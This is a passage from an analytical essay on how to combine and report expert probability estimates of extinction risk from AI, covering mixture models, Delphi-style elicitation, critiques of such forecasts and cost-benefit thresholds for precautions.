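Instead of choosing a rule that tolerates bad answers, we can write down how bad answers arise and calculate what follows. Let θ be the logarithm (to base ten) of the odds that a well-informed judge would give, and *x*ᵢ the logarithm of the odds that expert *i* gave. With probability 1 − ε the expert is informative, and the answer scatters around θ in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With probability ε the expert is uninformative, and the answer comes from a broad distribution *g* that has nothing to do with θ:

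P(*x*ᵢ | θ) = (1 − ε) × Normal(*x*ᵢ; θ, σ) + ε × *g*(*x*ᵢ)

If the experts are independent, we multiply these terms together for every possible θ and apply Bayes' rule. The calculation jointly estimates θ and the chance that each expert is informative.

We return to the five experts, using invented but reasonable numbers. Each has a 20% chance of being uninformative. Informative experts are typically off by a factor of ten, and an uninformative answer is equally likely to fall anywhere from one in a trillion to odds of 100 to 1 in favour. Before hearing the experts, we consider every θ in that range equally likely.

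| Answers | Geometric pool | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% becomes one in ten billion | 0.065% | 3% |
| 50% becomes 99% | 2.5% | 0.35% |

In both altered cases, the model's estimate moves in the opposite direction from the expert's changed answer. An estimate of one in ten billion is so far from the others that the chance that this expert is informative drops from 80% to about 0.1%. The model's estimate then depends on the other four experts, who are more worried on average, so it rises. The expert who says 99% likewise loses almost all influence, and the estimate falls.

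This is sensible if the outlier is a crank, but disastrous if the outlier is the only person who has found the flaw. The result also depends heavily on σ. If informative experts are often off by a factor of a hundred, the model gives the expert who says 99% a better than even chance of being informative. Nobody has measured σ for extinction estimates, because that would require knowing θ. And if many people who know nothing all write 5%, perhaps to sound moderate, the model will treat their agreement as evidence of knowledge.

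Wilson and colleagues group experts who reason alike, which helps with clusters. In their model, a decision-maker uses the experts' answers as data to update an earlier opinion, and answers can be more strongly correlated within a group than between groups. In a crude version of this, if the three lowest of our five experts all rely on the same argument, we can pool those three first and then pool the result with the other two answers. This raises the geometric pool from 1.0% to 4.6%.

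### Letting the experts respond to one another

Some disagreement comes from misunderstandings, which experts can clear up before anyone applies a formula. The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, is the classic procedure for this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer alone, see the group's answers and reasons without names, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. In the Sheffield method, experts instead meet and try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer of their discussion would believe. Wilson and colleagues warn that a few vocal people can dominate such meetings.

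Recent models of AI risk use a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Researchers split a danger into steps and ask experts about each one. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malicious software if its AI could solve coding problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again in private.

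*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a trial on ransomware attacks against small businesses. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part, and superforecasters led the discussion. The full design called for 50 sets of estimates from each expert, but the organisers skipped steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI.

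The procedure did not remove every odd answer. One expert gave a value a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and seems to have overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate whatever the AI could do. The organisers also checked whether experts who were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts strayed far from the group without being less certain.

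To combine the answers, the organisers fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each step. Then, many times over, they pick an expert at random and draw a value for every step from that expert's distributions. This gives each expert equal weight, like the arithmetic mean, but it averages complete forecasts instead of single steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a 90% chance of success while another gives each 10%. Their forecasts for the whole attack are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first would give 50% for each step and 25% for the attack, because it mixes one expert's view of the first step with the other's view of the second.

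In cybersecurity, experts can check many figures against past attacks. Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. The same test is hard to imagine for the chance that a superhuman AI wipes out humanity. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably understates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and suggest modelling those separately.

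*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger Delphi panel of 272 AI experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the severity of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the threshold in the 2022 tournament. The panel's mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no further measures. For dangerous AI capabilities it was 21.5%, falling to 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

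After three rounds of a Delphi study, the experts mostly agreed about the typical level of harm but still differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them.

When a group converges, its members may have learned from one another or just given in. Either way, their final answers are no longer independent, and extremizing them would count the shared reasons more than once. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers, which members gave before seeing anyone else's.

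### Why publish every answer?

Five experts who all say 1% have the same median and almost the same geometric pool as our original five, even though one of the original five considers the catastrophe as likely as not. Publishing the mean as well would reveal a difference, since it is 1% for the unanimous group and 12.2% for the original group, but it wouldn't show whether one person or several had caused it.

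An averaged curve can hide disagreement too. The main chart by Saeri and colleagues shows, for each risk, the average of the experts' probability distributions. If every expert gives a catastrophe a 20% chance, the chart looks the same as if a fifth of them are certain of it and the rest rule it out. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so readers can check which is closer to the truth. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) argues that a combined plot shouldn't suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and proposes curves that leave each expert a visible peak. But in a test with six imaginary experts, the peaks of two experts with the same median still merged into one. A list of individual answers keeps such experts separate.

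Individual answers also let readers calculate quantities that the organisers never asked about. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of extinction at 10% and another at 0.1%. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is then almost zero on the first estimate and 90% on the second, for an average of 45%. A reader who has only the mean annual risk, 5.05%, would calculate a 0.6% chance of survival, and one who has only the geometric pool of the annual risks, about 1%, would calculate 35%.

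Organisers who choose a rule after seeing the answers can pick the headline figure they prefer, which in our example could be 1% or 12%. They can prevent this by announcing the rule before the survey begins. If they also publish the answers, with names removed where necessary, anyone who distrusts the rule can apply another.

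## Should estimates this uncertain guide decisions?

A rough estimate can settle some decisions but not others. If a safety measure is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1%, it is worth adopting whether the risk is 1% or 10%. If it is worth its cost only above 5%, the same uncertainty leaves the decision open. Some critics argue that governments shouldn't act on expert estimates of extinction risk from AI at all.

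### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case against governments using such forecasts, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept the forecasts as research and as a possible help to companies, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a personal track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for AI.

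Car insurers have plenty of past cases, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison. People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

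A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

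That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that they never go below 1%, so they exaggerate every tiny risk. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

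These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. With the same assumptions and the logarithmic rule, about 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones. About a thousand would be enough if all the events had true probabilities below 1%. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about independent catastrophes, so the conclusion still holds.

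People can also interpret the same estimate very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers take only a vague fear from them.

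Similar complaints followed the warnings of September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that AI poses serious risks and that experts should explain them, but thinks a percentage implies evidence that doesn't exist. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as fraud with faked videos. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that risk analysts normally multiply the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. "AI" is too vague to be a hazard in this sense, and he doubts that anyone knows which outcomes are "similarly bad". The tournament's definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, answers the complaint about vague outcomes but not the one about "AI" as a hazard.

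Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, mocks the blogger Scott Alexander for putting the risk of extinction through AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the betting odds that Marco Rubio will be the Republican presidential candidate in 2028. The comparison shows that Alexander's estimate lacks a deadline, whereas the bet has a date on which it will be settled, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

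Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, raises a different objection in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, learning that the risk from AI is 10% doesn't help an official decide whether to guard against engineered viruses, cyberattacks or something else.

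### The case for using them

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but with a word that readers interpret differently. In one of Hickman's examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 now. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports the argument for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "negligible".

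Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also describes how its users judged the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers were publishing contradictory predictions at the time. This is a good example of a forecast tracking the news, but it is one success chosen by an employee, and the question had historical precedents and was answered within months.

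Katja Grace gives two reasons in AI Impacts' defence of its survey. The first is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. A survey is good evidence against this because it measures researchers' opinions, which are what the claim is about. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the 2024 round, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. That refutes the claim whether or not the researchers are right about AI.

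Grace's other reason is that every policy is a bet on the future. A government that declines to regulate AI is betting that the rules would cost more than the harm they would prevent. If officials don't use researchers' guesses, they will use their own, probably without writing them down. Grace doesn't want anyone to act on the exact numbers, and thinks the best response is often urgent study of the problems they point to.

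The forecasts may become easier to check. Harford describes a new project involving Philip Tetlock, who ran the study of political experts. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens, though a good record on those wouldn't prove that the forecasters understand the largest one.

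### What follows from "too unreliable"?

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. But someone who dismisses a forecast still has whatever opinion they had before. Acting as if the risk were zero would require more confidence than the forecasters have.

Unreliability also weakens claims that precautions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view, compares AI to electricity and the internet. That comparison may be right, but choosing it takes the same kind of judgement as comparing AI to a species that drives others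 extinct.

Their better answer is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a political principle, so no survey can refute it. It counts against a ban on releasing AI models openly, but hardly against paying for research or monitoring accidents. Governments also often put the burden on the people they restrict. For example, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

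Experts' unreliability doesn't justify drastic precautions either. The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a modest case for caution in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and some precautions. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology. If humanity then had a 90% chance of surviving it, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%.

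A commenter objected that superintelligence is very unlikely in any given decade, and that today's safety research wouldn't reduce the danger anyway. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely than usual in a decade of surprising AI progress. He left the second objection to people who know the research, but it matters more for spending, because money spent on reducing a 10% risk is wasted if nobody can reduce it.

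### When the exact number matters

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. The precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than *C*/*L*. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, for simplicity, makes extinction a loss of $8,000 trillion. An $800 billion precaution would then have to lower the probability of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. An $80 trillion precaution, which would take well over half of the world's yearly output, would have to lower it by more than 1 percentage point.

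The table applies these thresholds to the five experts whose estimates ran from 0.01% to 50%, for a measure that would halve the risk.

| Rule for combining the estimates | Pooled estimate | Risk removed | Pays at a threshold of 1%? | Pays at 0.01%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | 3.7% | 1.85% | Yes | Yes |
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.5% | No | Yes |
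| The same, extremized with a power of 2.5 | 0.001% | 0.0005% | No | No |

The expensive measure is justified under some pooling rules but not others. The cheaper one is justified under every rule except strong extremizing. A decision-maker could also skip the pooling and consider each expert's estimate separately. Four of the five estimates would justify the cheaper measure, and two would justify the expensive one.

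Someone who is unsure of the risk should use the mean of the possibilities when comparing costs with expected losses. If the risk is 90% likely to be 0.01% and 10% likely to be 10%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is about 1%. The mean is the right number for forecasters to report for this purpose, even though Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates by rewarding those who report the mean of a wide range.

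Surveys rarely include questions about how much risk a measure would remove. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is correct if the reduction is 0.1 percentage points. If it is 0.1% of an existing 1% risk, they would save about 80,000. Either reduction would justify a great deal of work by mathematicians, but nobody has shown that they can achieve either.

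Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the baseline is unclear too. For asteroids, the risk if people do nothing is easy to define. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. Two experts can both say 5% even though only one expects new laws. It helps to ask experts for one estimate with a specific measure and another without it. The 2025 Delphi panel on AI risks did roughly this for dangerous capabilities, and the 9.5-point difference between its two average estimates is the figure to compare with *C*/*L*.

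Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against cyberattacks is probably one such policy. The reader who objected to their confidence about restrictions added that such policies should also be adequate if the risk is high, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

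Under the flawed-argument formula, a report's estimate of one in a billion can become a total risk of about one in a million once the chance of a mistake is included. With 8 billion lives at stake, this raises the expected deaths from 8 to about 8,000, but the increase depends almost entirely on guesses.

Some people also count everyone who might live in the future. If that is 10 million billion people, a risk of one in a million means 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive. Almost any precaution would then seem worthwhile, however weak the reason for it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

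One proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such men do not worry about. But small risks add up. Someone who ignores 10,000 independent dangers, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, has a 39% chance of meeting at least one.

Another limit is to cap the loss, for example by counting only people alive today. This prevents infinite or astronomical values from dominating the calculation, but it doesn't change the estimate of 8,000 expected deaths.

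It seems better to be equally suspicious of both sides of the decision. The judgment that cancelling an experiment is safe could also be wrong, for example because the experiment would have led to a discovery that later saved humanity. As with the dropped pencil, such bare possibilities roughly offset each other unless someone describes a mechanism that works in only one direction.

Most published estimates for AI are too high to raise this problem. With an estimate of 1%, for example, the difficulty is deciding whether to believe it. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was 0.38%, which is 38 times Buffon's cutoff of 0.01%, and people insure their homes against fires that are less than 0.38% likely in any given year.

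### Alternatives to opinion

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on threats to humanity's survival. The estimates in 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data or a model. The table shows how Beard, Rowe and Fox rated the main methods.

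| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
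| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Historical rates can mislead when the record is short, even though they look objective. An asteroid strike with a yearly probability of 0.4% has a 67% chance of not happening in a century. If it doesn't happen, a naive analyst would put the risk at zero. The risk modeller Gordon Woo proposes counting near misses as well, which requires someone to judge how close an event must come to count as one.

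Analysts can estimate the probability of an event with no past record by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Two teams used this method to estimate the risk that research on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic, combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that safeguards fail. They used the same model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the safety record differently.

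A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through its possible causes, and marks whether they must occur together or one is enough. It shows where a safeguard would help most. But the analyst has to think of every cause, and fault trees deal poorly with causes that affect one another. Bayesian networks handle such causes better by giving each event a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. Where data are scarce, people have to estimate most of those probabilities, and their estimates can determine the result.

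Researchers have also adapted large scientific models, such as climate models, to estimate these risks. The models' builders were mostly interested in more likely outcomes, so a catastrophe appears only as an outlier, and a specialist has to judge whether it reflects a real risk or a fault in the model. Prediction markets work poorly for human extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

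Beard and colleagues' ratings of the methods are themselves judgements, which they call informal. They found no method that was best overall. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Seth Baum replied that more rigorous methods are usually harder to use. Beard and colleagues accept this, but think researchers could easily improve both rigour and ease of use. For example, stating one's reasoning and uncertainty takes little extra work. Models are most useful for showing which judgements an estimate depends on, so that specialists can argue about each one. Models of AI risk cannot yet replace those judgements with measurements.

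### What a report of expert opinion should disclose

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that publish only combined numbers, but they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing the forecasters' reasons. AI Impacts discloses its response rate, its invitation and the effect of different wordings. A report that a decision-maker could use would contain at least the following:

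- the exact event, the deadline, the date of the answers, and what respondents were to assume about laws and other precautions
- how the organisers chose and paid the experts, how many declined, and what interests the experts have
- the full wording of each question, with separate results for each version
- the checks for careless answers, and the results with and without the answers that failed them
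- every individual answer, without names if necessary, and the rule for combining them, which the organisers should fix in advance
- the experts' main reasons, and which of those reasons outsiders can check
- for each measure under discussion, the estimated risk with it and without it.

The report should also state the probability and the confidence in it separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this by using "likely" to describe the chance of an outcome and a separate confidence rating to describe the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Readers could then see that an estimate of 1% for a well-studied asteroid has stronger support than an estimate of 1% for AI.

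Experts can make an uncertain estimate more useful by adding what would change it, and how soon. If a one-year study could move a 1% estimate to 0.1% or 10%, a government might pay for the study before deciding on an expensive measure. If nothing is likely to change the estimate for twenty years, waiting for better evidence amounts to a decision not to act.
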